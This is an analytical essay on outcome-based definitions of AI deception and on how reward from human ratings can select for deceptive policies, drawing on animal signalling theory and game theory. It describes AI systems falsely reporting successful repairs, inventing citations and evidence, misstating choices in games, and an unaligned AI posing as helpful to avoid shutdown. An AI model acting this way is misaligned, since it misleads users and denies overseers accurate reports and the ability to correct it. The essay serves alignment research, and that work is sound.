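# Outcome-based definitions of AI deception and what they imply about training signals

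## Deception, belief and training signals

In AI research, deception usually means that an AI system causes false beliefs in the people or other AI systems it communicates with. Definitions differ on what else it requires. In everyday use, deception requires an intent to mislead. Some definitions written for AI systems are instead outcome-based: a system deceives if its behaviour systematically causes false beliefs that serve its objective, whether or not it intends them or knows the truth. Training also selects behaviour by its results, making high-scoring behaviour more common. When the score depends on what someone has come to believe, deception in the outcome-based sense may be one way to raise it.

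Suppose an assistant repairs faulty programs for a user who cannot read code. After each job the assistant writes a report, and the user gives the report a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Some repairs fail, but the user has only the report to go by when rating it. "I found the fault, fixed it and tested the result" earns a thumbs-up more often than "I changed something and am not sure it helped". If the developer trains the assistant on these ratings, the training favours reports that sound good, and accuracy affects the rating only as far as the user can detect it.

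Raters are often in this position. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse: whether the output is correct, whether a person short of time approves of it, and the automatic score that stands in for that person during training. In their experiments, training raised approval but barely changed correctness.

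### Policies, rewards and human feedback

Training changes a system's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose an output in each situation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, and the possible outputs are turning the heater on or off. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. Over many rounds, the choices that earned reward become more frequent, until the thermostat heats the room only when it is cold, although nobody programmed that rule. For a language model, the situation is the user's prompt, the output is a whole response, and the policy gives each possible response a probability.

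A training signal is a score that training uses to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. Its most common form is a reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them according to several reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. OpenAI published this description after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that such feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

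Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known way of turning people's opinions into a training signal. In Lambert's account, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model is therefore trained on predictions of human judgement, which include any mistakes people regularly make. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Another part rewards results that a program can verify, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, regardless of how persuasive the working is.

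### Beliefs and credences

A credence is the probability that a speaker or listener gives to a statement. The user who reads the confident report might have a credence of 0.9 that the repair works, which might drop to 0.4 after the program crashes. To measure credence, Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators to choose a confidence of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent that an output was correct, and treated anything above 50 as approval. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the listener is a language model that plays a juror in historical criminal trials. After each message from a model playing the prosecutor, it reports the probability that it would convict.

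One way to avoid the question of whether a language model in a juror's role believes anything is to define belief by conduct. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition of deception in which the target need only "accept" a falsehood, meaning act as though it were true. Under that definition, the user believes in the repair if they install the program and move on, and an AI listener can believe things in the same limited sense.

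Most definitions of deception treat belief as something one has or lacks, whereas training signals tend to use credences. Applying these definitions to credences requires deciding what counts as a false belief. A credence of 0.95 in a false statement clearly does, but a credence of 0.6 does only if the threshold is that low or if error is measured by the distance between credence and truth.

### The traditional definition and the outcome-based alternative

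The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* begins with the dictionary definition of deceiving, "To cause to believe what is false", and finds it too broad. Under that definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive. Steffi would also deceive Paul if she mistakenly thought there was no philosophy talk on Friday, told him so, and he believed her. The traditional definition excludes both cases because it requires the deceiver to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

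The philosopher Thomas Carson relaxes the last condition. In his version, the deceiver does not have to believe the statement is false, as long as they do not believe it is true. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Michael has deceived Gertrude under Carson's version but not under the stricter one. Both versions require the speaker to intentionally cause the listener to hold a false belief that the speaker does not hold.

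Neither version requires a lie, or even a statement. A person can deceive by packing a bag to suggest they are going on holiday, by keeping silent, or by saying something true that implies something false. For example, the repair assistant could run one trivial test and then report that "every test I ran passed". Unlike lying, deception also has to succeed. If the report does not mislead the user, the assistant has at most attempted to deceive them.

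The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who reject the requirement of intention and hold that people can deceive inadvertently or by mistake. On their view, Steffi does deceive Paul. Their opponents use "deceive" only for intentional cases and "mislead" for both intentional and unintentional ones. Part of the later argument about AI systems is about this same choice of words.

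An outcome-based definition still requires a false belief, but it replaces the conditions on the speaker's mind with a condition on the pattern of behaviour. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition also excludes Steffi's slip, but here because the slip is not part of a pattern and does not promote any outcome. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes deception from error in a similar way, by whether the listener's response benefits the system, for instance by raising its reward.

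The two definitions require different evidence about the repair assistant. Suppose that after some months of training it reports success on nearly every job, including the failures, and users believe it. On the traditional definition, a tester must still find out whether the assistant intends to mislead users and whether it believes the failed repairs worked. On the outcome-based definition, a record of jobs, reports and users' beliefs is enough, together with the fact that success reports earn higher ratings. The outcome-based definition can also be the narrower of the two. A single deliberate falsehood that fools one user and fits no wider pattern is deception on the traditional definition, but may not be on one that requires the false beliefs to be systematic.

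### The claim about training signals

A belief-scored signal is a training signal whose value depends on what a listener believes after the system's output. The claim at issue is that any such signal selects for policies that are deceptive in the outcome-based sense. Kenton and colleagues make an early, cautious version of this claim. They warn that a system with an incentive to be convincing may deceive, since a simple lie is sometimes easier to convey than a complicated truth. They were discussing debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and they still hoped that what people find convincing would correlate well with what is true.

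The claim, when stated for any belief-scored signal, covers two different kinds of score. Suppose *b* is the listener's credence that the repair works, and *y* is 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. A reward for a particular belief rises with *b* whatever *y* is, and the simplest example is a score equal to *b*. A reward for an accurate belief depends on how close *b* is to *y*, for example 1 − (*b* − *y*)².

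Suppose that six repairs in ten work, and that the user trusts the reports, with a credence of 0.9 that the repair worked after a report of success and 0.1 after a report of failure. On the reward for a given belief, an assistant that always reports truthfully averages 0.58, and one that always reports success averages 0.90. The order reverses on the reward for an accurate belief, where the truthful assistant averages 0.99 and the other 0.67. Both rewards depend on the user's belief, but only the reward for accuracy also depends on the facts. That reward requires someone who can find out whether the repair worked, and all the figures assume that the user never loses trust in the reports.

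Researchers have trained models on both kinds. Wei and colleagues reward the prosecuting model for the juror's final credence in conviction minus the initial credence, plus a small term for correct formatting. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards a persuading model each turn for the change in its listener's measured belief. These rewards add up to half the difference between the last belief and the first, and a separate reward at the end depends on the conversation's outcome. Neither paper's belief reward depends on whether the belief is true.

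*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) scores a text on how accurate its reader's beliefs are, using the logarithm of the probability that the reader then gives to the correct answer to a related question. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the expected score is highest only when the reader's forecast matches the true probabilities. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trains a model to judge which of two images people prefer. A second model reads the first model's reasoning, and part of the first model's reward is the amount by which the second model's probability for the correct image exceeds one half.

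Human approval can fall on either side of this division, depending on how thoroughly the rater can check the work. A thumbs-up depends on the rater's belief that the work is good, as well as on tone and length. Thorough checking makes that belief follow the facts, so approval works much like a reward for correctness. If the rater cannot check the work, approval is close to a reward for producing the belief that it is good.

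### Selecting for a policy and producing it

A signal selects for a kind of policy when policies of that kind score higher than their rivals, so that enough training tends towards them. This is a weaker claim than saying that training will produce such a policy. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, make the stronger claim when they write that systems with sufficient capability and incentive inevitably engage in deception once outside conditions trigger it.

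A policy that the training signal favours might still never appear, because training can only reinforce behaviour that the model tries. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, suggests that many current models finish training without certain high-scoring forms of cheating because they never happened to try them. Developers also commonly subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, as Lambert explains, and this can keep a policy close to its earlier behaviour even where different behaviour would score better. Other signals can also interfere, since a signal seldom acts alone. In OpenAI's account, a tendency that one reward encouraged stayed small as long as another reward suppressed it.

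Comparing a model before and after training is better evidence of whether the training signal selected for deception than examining only the trained model. An honest model may never have tried deceiving during training, and a deceptive one may have picked up the habit from the text it first learned from. In the trials that Wei and colleagues staged with a hard-to-persuade juror, the prosecuting model invented about one piece of evidence per game before training and more than six after a hundred training steps. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated audiences and reported a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Their result is less direct evidence because sales are a looser measure of belief than a juror's stated credence.

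### Three objections to the definition

One can accept all of this about scores and still deny that it concerns deception. The most familiar objection is that deception requires intention, so a policy that causes false beliefs without aiming to do so misleads people but does not deceive them. A second is that deception requires self-awareness, so a deceiver must have some grasp of its own state of mind and of the difference between what it thinks and what it conveys. A third is that a speaker does not deceive when it believes what it says. On this view, if the repair assistant itself gives a high probability to "the repair works", its false report is a mistake, even if training has rewarded exactly that kind of mistake. Wei and colleagues adopt this last restriction in their terminology, calling an invented piece of evidence deception only when the model recognises that the record does not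 support it, and hallucination otherwise.

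## Definitions that count false beliefs and leave intention out

Outcome-based definitions came to AI research from the study of animals, where biologists wanted to describe deception without knowing what an animal thinks. Some animals give an alarm call when no predator is near and take the food their frightened neighbours leave behind. An observer can see that the call was false and that the caller ate more because of it. It is far harder to establish whether the caller intended its neighbours to believe a predator was near.

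### False signals that pay

Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, build on a definition that Mitchell proposed in 1986. Their version requires that a receiver registers a signal, Y, and responds in a way that would be appropriate if Y meant X, although X is not the case. For example, Y might be an alarm call and X the presence of a predator. Observers infer what Y means to receivers from the fact that signallers usually produce Y when X is the case and receivers respond as though it were. The conditions refer to the receiver's response, in this example fleeing, instead of its beliefs.

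Mitchell's conditions do not separate deception from mistakes. A nervous bird that takes a falling branch for a hawk also sends its neighbours fleeing from nothing. Searcy and Nowicki therefore add a benefit to the signaller, so that deception occurs when:

1. a receiver registers Y from a signaller;
2. the receiver's response (a) benefits the signaller and (b) would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
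3. X is not the case.

Biologists use the term "functional deception" for false signals that benefit the signaller, to distinguish them from intentional deception. A false signal that brings the signaller no benefit is an error. A signaller benefits, in this sense, if the response increases the share of its genes in later generations. Searcy and Nowicki consider mental states largely irrelevant to how natural selection shapes signals. A false alarm has the same effect on the caller's reproductive success whether or not the caller can form an intention.

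Deception of this kind depends on signals being mostly honest, because no bird would flee from a call that had nothing to do with predators. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, expect that once evolution reaches a stable state, signals will be reliable enough for receivers to do better by responding than by ignoring them. Some signals can still be false. For an AI system that writes in English, this mostly honest use already exists, because its users have learned from other people what "I tested the repair" means.

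### From beliefs to probabilities

The philosopher Brian Skyrms restated the idea mathematically in the book *Signals* (2010), using sender-receiver games. The sender observes which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action, and the state and the action determine what each player gains. For Skyrms, a signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender sends such signals systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Skyrms uses probabilities instead of beliefs because the theory is meant to cover even bacteria. Probabilities also suit training signals, which tend to use credences.

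Fallis and Lewis (2019), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept this general view but argue that Skyrms's test counts too many signals as misleading. In their counterexample, a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find it empty, so your probabilities for the three cups change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If the ball is under the second cup, your probability for the first cup, a false location, has gone up, so the empty cup counts as misleading under Skyrms's test even though you have only learned where the ball is not.

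They fix this by asking whether the whole set of probabilities has become less accurate, as measured by a scoring rule. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared distances between the probabilities and the truth, so a lower score is better. When you find the third cup empty, your score improves from 0.67 to 0.50. It also improves under the logarithmic rule, which depends only on the probability of the true state. Accuracy improves in this case on every measure that philosophers have proposed.

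One of their games, about an imaginary species, includes a signal that does mislead. Females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, in equal numbers, and signal their type to males, who choose where to mate. Amphibious females give the terrestrial signal 2 times in 9, and terrestrial females give the amphibious signal equally often. A male who receives the terrestrial signal therefore assigns 7/9 to "terrestrial" and 2/9 to "amphibious". If the female is amphibious, the probability he assigns to the truth has fallen from 1/3 to 2/9, and his Brier score has worsened from 0.67 to 1.21. She earns 10, whereas she would earn 2 if he knew her type. His response is the best available to him given how often females send each signal, so a sender can deceive a receiver who is fully adapted to its habits.

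Different scoring rules can give opposite results for the same statement. In an example from a reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, a forum essay by Zack M. Davis, a seeker thinks an object is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses point the right way, and the rest are hostile and point the opposite way. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, but the probability for north also rises, from 1/4 to 1/3. The seeker is therefore better informed under the logarithmic rule, but worse off under the Brier score, which rises from 0.75 to 0.89 (lower is better). The seeker will also walk south. Fallis and Lewis leave open which rule is correct, so anyone who applies their definition to a case like this must choose one.

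These definitions have more trouble when the receiver adapts. A predatory firefly can imitate the mating signal of another species and eat the males that approach. In Davis's version, an approaching firefly starts with a probability of 1/3 that the area contains a mate, 1/6 that it contains a predator and 1/2 that it contains nothing. When the mimicry is new, the flash convinces the firefly that a mate is there. After the prey species has adapted, the same flash raises the probability of a mate to 2/3 and of a predator to 1/3. The probability of a predator has doubled, so the predator's flash now makes its victim's probabilities more accurate.

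In their 2019 paper, Fallis and Lewis accepted the consequence that such mimicry, although sneaky, no longer counts as deceptive. They changed their position in a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, which offers a new account of what a signal conveys. On that account, the mimic does mislead its victim.

The same difficulty can arise with the repair assistant. Suppose it reports success on every job, and every user has learned this. A report of success then leaves the user's credence that the repair worked at 0.6, the proportion of repairs that work. Because the report doesn't change anyone's credence, it misleads nobody by that measure, even though it is literally false in four cases out of ten. Whether a policy causes false beliefs therefore depends on its listeners as well as its outputs.

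### What the benefit has to explain

Fallis and Lewis replace the traditional definition's requirement of intention with a requirement that the misleading signal benefit its sender. Either requirement excludes signals that mislead by accident. A person who misleads intentionally has a reason to do so, and something, such as natural selection, reinforces a misleading signal that benefits its sender.

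This works only if one compares the benefit with the right alternative. Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with what the sender would get if the receiver knew the truth. Fallis and Lewis describe a game in which a misleading signal earns the sender 4 in a certain state, while full knowledge on the receiver's part would earn the sender 0, so the sender benefits by Skyrms's standard. But the sender can also use a signal that conveys no information, which earns 12, and the sender's average payoff in that state is 4.5. Fallis and Lewis then apply the replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which signals with above-average payoffs become more frequent and signals with below-average payoffs become less frequent. The misleading signal becomes rarer, even though it earns more than revealing the truth would, because the uninformative signal earns even more.

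Skyrms's definition requires harm to the receiver, but Searcy and Nowicki's does not. Fallis and Lewis argue against requiring it, both because people sometimes deceive others to benefit them, as with white lies, and because the receiver's loss does not help explain why anyone sends the signal. Dropping the requirement makes a definition broader. Martínez argues in *Deception as cooperation* that outcome-based definitions, Skyrms's in particular, are already too broad, because they class some perfectly cooperative exchanges as deceptive. In those exchanges, the sender and receiver jointly manage an imperfect channel, and neither exploits the other.

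### From fitness to reward

Kenton and colleagues applied Searcy and Nowicki's conditions to an AI signaller and a human receiver. They kept the structure but defined "benefit" as a lower loss (a measure of error that training is meant to reduce) or a higher reward. This does not imply that the system enjoys anything.

This substitution makes the definition a statement about training. Biologists usually have to infer fitness because it is hard to measure, whereas developers choose the reward and can look up its value. If a user's false belief leads to a thumbs-up, and training rewards the thumbs-up, the condition that makes the output deceptive also helps reinforce it. Davis similarly interprets rewards in signalling games mechanically, so that whatever earns more reward happens more often. The replicator dynamics work in nearly the same way as reinforcement learning.

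By this definition, a deceptive output brings some benefit through the listener's response, since a falsehood that brought none would count as an error. The definition alone does not show that training produces deception. Showing that requires evidence that a particular training signal rewards outputs that cause false beliefs, and that these outputs score better than the alternatives. The comparison with alternatives matters because, in one game, a misleading signal scores better than an honest one but worse than silence.

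Distinguishing deception from error is useful in practice. If the repair assistant gives the wrong name for a function it changed, and the user neither notices nor cares, the mistake is an error. If it claims to have run tests that it never ran, and the claim improves its ratings, the claim is deceptive. Kenton and colleagues doubt that developers can eliminate all errors, because errors have many causes, including chance. They are more hopeful about deception, because developers control what benefits the system. More training on the same ratings would reinforce the false claim about the tests but not the wrong function name.

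Kenton and colleagues' account is less precise about a system that has finished training and no longer receives rewards. For such cases they offer a second reading, in which the benefit depends on the objective that the system seems to pursue in unfamiliar situations. That objective might differ from the one its developers trained it on. But researchers would have to infer it from behaviour, much as biologists infer fitness, and would lose the main advantage of using the reward.

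#### Withheld signals and white lies

Kenton and colleagues also count withholding a signal as deception, which Searcy and Nowicki do not. Animals competing for mates or threatening each other do not owe each other information, and Searcy and Nowicki see a problem with counting silence as deception even among cooperating animals. An animal might call only when it finds more food than it can eat. Its neighbours would like to hear about smaller finds too, but the calls they do hear are reliable, and the silence breaks no convention. Kenton and colleagues reply that people expect an aligned assistant to cooperate with them, so its omissions should count.

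The two positions are closer than they look once we consider what users infer from an omission. If the repair assistant usually mentions failed tests, its users will take a report without a warning to mean that nothing failed, so leaving out a warning about a failed test causes a false belief, as a false statement would. If the assistant never mentions tests, the same omission may leave users no worse informed than before. Fallis and Lewis would say that this keeps users ignorant without deceiving them.

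Kenton and colleagues count white lies as deception because their definition, like Searcy and Nowicki's, does not require harm to the receiver. They prefer to know when an assistant's statements are untrue, even if the untruth benefits the listener.

### What "systematic" has to mean

Park and colleagues' definition does not strictly require the system to have a goal of producing false beliefs, although the phrase "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth" sounds like a reference to goals. They explain in their appendix that the false beliefs only need to be systematically, not coincidentally, related to some outcome involved in the system's training or functioning.

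They do think some AI systems may have beliefs and goals. Their main argument relies on functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or desire because of the role it plays in producing behaviour, whatever the system is made of. But they want the definition to work even if they are wrong about this. If language models only play roles, they can still learn to play deceptive ones. If the models only predict the next word, some of their predictions still lead people to true beliefs and others to false ones, and observers can tell which.

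Park and colleagues' definition therefore relies on the word "systematic" to make much of the distinction that other definitions make with intention. The simplest reading, that the false beliefs occur often, is too weak, as an example in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows. A program tosses one coin to determine whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and another to determine whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and conceal the trade. Weighted coins could make this the usual result, but the effect on the user would still play no part in producing it. Shkolnikov concludes that the definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model chose a particular response.

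One of Park and colleagues' own examples raises the same doubt. Language models sometimes repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. These errors are regular and come from training models to imitate human text, which is an outcome other than the truth. But a model trained to predict text gets the same score for predicting the misconception whether or not anyone believes it. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, this is an error rather than deception, because the model doesn't benefit from the reader's response. Park and colleagues count it as deception because the pattern can mislead many people, whatever its origin.

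A stricter reading of "systematic" would require that the false belief help explain the behaviour. Shkolnikov proposes a test for this, using a model that trades shares and then reports what it did. Falsely denying insider trading protects the model's gains, but falsely confessing to it gains the model nothing. A model that prefers the falsehood only when it has traded on inside information is responding to what the falsehood achieves, whereas a model that is merely inaccurate might err in both directions. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit also requires an intent to mislead, so passing the test is evidence of deceit in that sense, but not proof.

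Under an outcome-based definition, the test can miss behaviour that no longer varies with its payoff. A butterfly has misleading wings because they misled predators in the past, and it cannot change them when no predator is looking. Similarly, a repair assistant might report success on every job, even to users who will check, because earlier users' ratings rewarded such reports. Tests of the finished assistant would find no sensitivity to the payoff, but comparing it with a copy trained on a different reward could reveal that the payoff produced the habit. If "systematic" is to exclude the coins and include the butterfly, it has to mean that false beliefs help to explain the behaviour, either through the system's present responses or through the history that shaped them.

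### Three conditions and three tests

Chen and colleagues give the most detailed of these definitions in their 2025 survey of AI deception. A signal is deceptive, in their account, if it meets three conditions:

- (i) The receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain. The gain may be immediate or distant, direct or indirect.
- (ii) The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes, allowing for limits on the receiver's rationality.
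- (iii) The receiver's belief is out of line with the signaller's belief, although it need not be false.

Condition (i) extends the benefit that Searcy and Nowicki require to include potential and indirect gains. It therefore covers deception whose benefit comes later, such as an early lie that builds trust. But the condition is very easy to meet unless a tester first specifies which gain to look for, because almost any answer that pleases a user might lead to more use of the system.

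Condition (ii) serves the same purpose as "appropriate if Y meant X". It ties the action to the belief, so a user who gives a thumbs-up because the page looks attractive does not count as responding to a deceptive claim in the text. Allowing for limited rationality is sensible because a person with a few minutes to judge a program cannot be expected to reason perfectly about it.

In condition (iii), Chen and colleagues compare the listener's belief with the signaller's belief, whereas the other outcome-based definitions, from Searcy and Nowicki, Kenton and colleagues, and Park and colleagues, compare it with the facts. Suppose the repair assistant gives a probability of 0.2 to its repair working but reports success, and the repair happens to work. The user now has a true belief that differs from the assistant's, so condition (iii) is met. A definition that requires a false belief would class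 this as an attempt at most. Now suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.9 to its repair working and reports success, and the user believes it, but the repair fails. The user's belief is false, but it agrees with the assistant's, so condition (iii) is not met.

The survey then adds a clause under which deception is sustained if, over a series of signals, the receiver's beliefs persistently diverge from the facts in a way that increases, or could increase, the signaller's gain. An assistant that confidently reports success on one failed repair after another could meet this clause even if no single report meets condition (iii). The survey's summary of its definition also refers to signals that systematically induce false beliefs. Whether a speaker's credence should matter is a separate dispute, but condition (iii) brings a question about the system's mind back into a definition that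 was meant to avoid such questions. Before applying the condition, a tester would need some way to measure what the system believes.

Chen and colleagues also propose three observable tests for telling deception from hallucination, in which a model fabricates content that its sources don't support. The signal should become more likely as its benefit to the signaller grows. It should recur in similar situations and strengthen over time, as a learned pattern would. And it should produce that benefit by changing the receiver's beliefs and actions, which researchers can check by controlled intervention. They count a hallucination that passes all three tests as deception, without inferring intent. None of the tests measures the system's own belief, so they fit the clause on sustained deception better than they fit condition (iii).

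In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) ran an experiment similar to the test about payoffs, using a definition based on Mitchell's. They gave 18 language models, including some from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, a series of two-player games. In the standard version, the model chose A or B and sent the other player a message in its own words, and then the other player chose. The prompts didn't tell the model to deceive. They ran each condition 144 times and counted how often the message misstated the model's choice.

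The experiments varied whether a false message could be useful. In one game the players' interests conflicted, in another both players could get their best result together, and in a third every payoff was zero. In another version the other player chose first, so the message could not affect the outcome. All the models misstated their choices in at least some conditions, and they were generally more likely to do so when it could benefit them, a difference that random inaccuracy would not produce.

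The experiment does not show whether the models' messages meet Chen and colleagues' test of causal impact. Taylor and Bergen ask whether a message would help the model if a trusting, rational player acted on it, and do not require that anyone came to believe it. They measure benefit in the points described in the prompt, which need not match anything that training rewarded. The results are good evidence that the models' false messages depend on incentives in the situation, but weaker evidence about where that tendency came from.

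### An invented citation

A single case shows how these definitions differ. An assistant answers a question about medieval trade and cites a journal article that does not exist. The user does not look it up, trusts the answer more because of it, and gives a thumbs-up. Answers with citations earn better ratings on average, and the developer trains the assistant on the ratings. The assistant invents citations only occasionally at first, but after training it does so whenever it has no real source, and users continue to trust it.

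In their survey, Chen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a model makes up references only because it lacks access to real ones. They classify these references as errors, or as beneficial errors if they happen to win praise. The references become deceptive once the model consistently produces them in a way that gains trust or influences decisions. The table applies each definition to the first invented citation that earns a thumbs-up and then to the trained habit, both when the assistant assigns low credence to the article's existence and when it assigns high credence.

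| Definition | First success | Habit, low credence | Habit, high credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Fallis and Lewis | Deceptive if reinforcement is under way | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Park and colleagues | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Chen and colleagues, conditions (i) to (iii) | Depends on the assistant's credence | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
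| Chen and colleagues, sustained deception | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Chen and colleagues, three tests | Not deceptive | Deceptive if all three are passed | Deceptive if all three are passed |

The definitions disagree about the first time a model happens to be rewarded for referring to an article that does not exist. This case meets every condition that Kenton and colleagues set, because the user responds as though the article existed, the response raises the reward, and the article does not exist. Their benefit condition excludes errors that bring no reward, but not an error that raises the reward by chance. Park and colleagues exclude such an error by requiring a pattern. Under their definition, however, the same output changes from an error to deception during training, with no sharp point at which this happens.

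A researcher could apply the three tests to the habit of inventing citations. They could vary how much the ratings reward citations and see whether invented ones become more common, then check whether the inventions recur across topics. To test causal impact, they could show some users the answer with the invented citation and others the same answer without it, and compare the two groups' credences and ratings. If the citation changes neither, the habit has some other cause, such as imitation of academic writing.

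The definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* also applies only if the algorithm does not itself operate as though the falsehood were true. If a user asks for a quotation from an article the assistant invented, and the assistant tries to retrieve the article, it is operating as though the article existed. An assistant that makes up the quotation without looking for the article is harder to classify. This condition concerns the system's conduct rather than its belief, but it still makes the classification depend on more than the effect on the listener.

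A tester must also decide which belief to examine. Suppose the assistant's answer about medieval trade is correct but cites an invented article. The citation gives the user a false belief about the evidence, but it also makes the user more confident in the correct answer. A reward for accurate beliefs about medieval trade would therefore favour the citation, even though it is deceptive about the article.

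Finally, the assistant could cite a real article, with the correct author, title and date, that discusses medieval trade but does not support its answer. The user wrongly takes the citation to mean that the article supports the answer, and rates the answer more highly for that reason. Searcy and Nowicki's conditions cover this case unchanged, because X is whatever the signal means to the receiver, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* explicitly includes outputs that are technically true but misleading. A program that checks only whether cited articles exist would accept the citation. If a developer added this check to the training signal and kept the reward for user ratings, the assistant would no longer be rewarded for inventing articles, but it could still get the same thumbs-up for citing irrelevant real ones.

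## A causal definition of the incentive to deceive

The definitions so far classify behaviour already observed. A developer choosing a reward would rather know in advance whether deception will increase the agent's reward. For this purpose, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) define an incentive to deceive in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*. Their definition draws on the one Kenton and colleagues gave in words, but is stated in terms of games, so anyone who can write down the players, their information and their payoffs can calculate whether the incentive exists.

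The definition compares what the target of a possible deception does with what the target would do if it saw the truth. It does not mention beliefs or intentions, because attributing either to an AI system is contentious.

### Games as diagrams

Ward and colleagues draw each game as a multi-agent influence diagram, made of nodes and arrows. Chance nodes stand for facts that no player chooses, decision nodes for the players' choices, and utility nodes for their payoffs. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's value depends on the node where the arrow starts. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the player sees the earlier node's value before choosing.

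If the diagram has no arrow from a variable to a decision, the decision-maker doesn't observe that variable. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an automated hiring system that sees whether an applicant went to university but not whether the applicant is hard-working. The diagram has an arrow to the hiring decision from going to university, but not from being hard-working.

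A player's policy is a best response if no other policy would give the player a higher average payoff, given what the others do. The game is in a Nash equilibrium when every player's policy is a best response to the rest. A training signal that rewards the AI according to its payoff in these games selects for a best response to the people it deals with.

### The shutdown game

In Ward and colleagues' main example, an AI is either aligned with human preferences or unaligned, with equal probability. The AI knows which it is, but the human does not. The AI chooses whether to help humans, and the human sees this choice and decides whether to shut the AI down.

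Let V be 1 if the AI is aligned and −1 if it is unaligned. The AI (the "signaller", S) chooses D_S, which is 1 if it helps and −1 if it doesn't. The human (the "target", T) chooses D_T, which is 1 if they leave the AI running and −1 if they shut it down. The AI's payoff is V·D_S + 10·D_T, and the human's is V·D_T. An aligned AI prefers to help and an unaligned one prefers not to, but both care ten times as much about staying on. The human wants to keep aligned AIs running and shut down unaligned ones.

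Suppose the human judges by conduct, leaving helpful AIs running and shutting down the others. The payoffs are then as follows.

| AI's type | AI's choice | Human's response | AI's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Helps | Leaves it running | 11 | 1 |
| Aligned | Does not help | Shuts it down | −11 | −1 |
| Unaligned | Helps | Leaves it running | 9 | −1 |
| Unaligned | Does not help | Shuts it down | −9 | 1 |

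An unaligned AI gets 9 by posing as helpful and −9 by acting openly, so the AI's best response is to help whatever its type. The human's policy is also a best response to an AI that always helps. The human can't infer the AI's type from its help, and if both types are equally likely, the human averages 0 whether they shut it down or leave it running. The two policies therefore form an equilibrium in which the AI always helps and the human never shuts it down. A human who could see the AI's type would average 1.

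### From influence to deception

Ward and colleagues build their definition in three steps, starting with an incentive to influence. At an equilibrium, the AI has an incentive to influence the human's decision if some other AI policy meets two conditions. The policy must earn the AI less against the human's current policy, and every best response the human could make to it must lead to a different decision from the equilibrium one.

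In the shutdown game, a naive AI that helps only when it is aligned is inferior in this sense. Against the human in the table, it averages 1, while an AI that always helps averages 10. The human's best response to the naive AI is to shut it down whenever it does not help, which happens half the time, but at the equilibrium the human never shuts the AI down. The AI therefore has an incentive to influence the human's decision.

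One player can influence another without conveying information, for instance by offering payment. To pick out influence that works through information about V, Ward and colleagues add an information link from V to the human's decision and solve the game again. The AI has an incentive to signal V if it has an incentive to influence the human in the original game but has none at any equilibrium of the new one. When V is the AI's type, a human who sees it shuts down every unaligned AI, however it behaves, so the AI's behavior no longer affects the human's decision. Its influence in the original game therefore depended entirely on the human not knowing V. An incentive to signal, in this sense, includes an incentive to hide information, as when the AI helps whether or not it is aligned.

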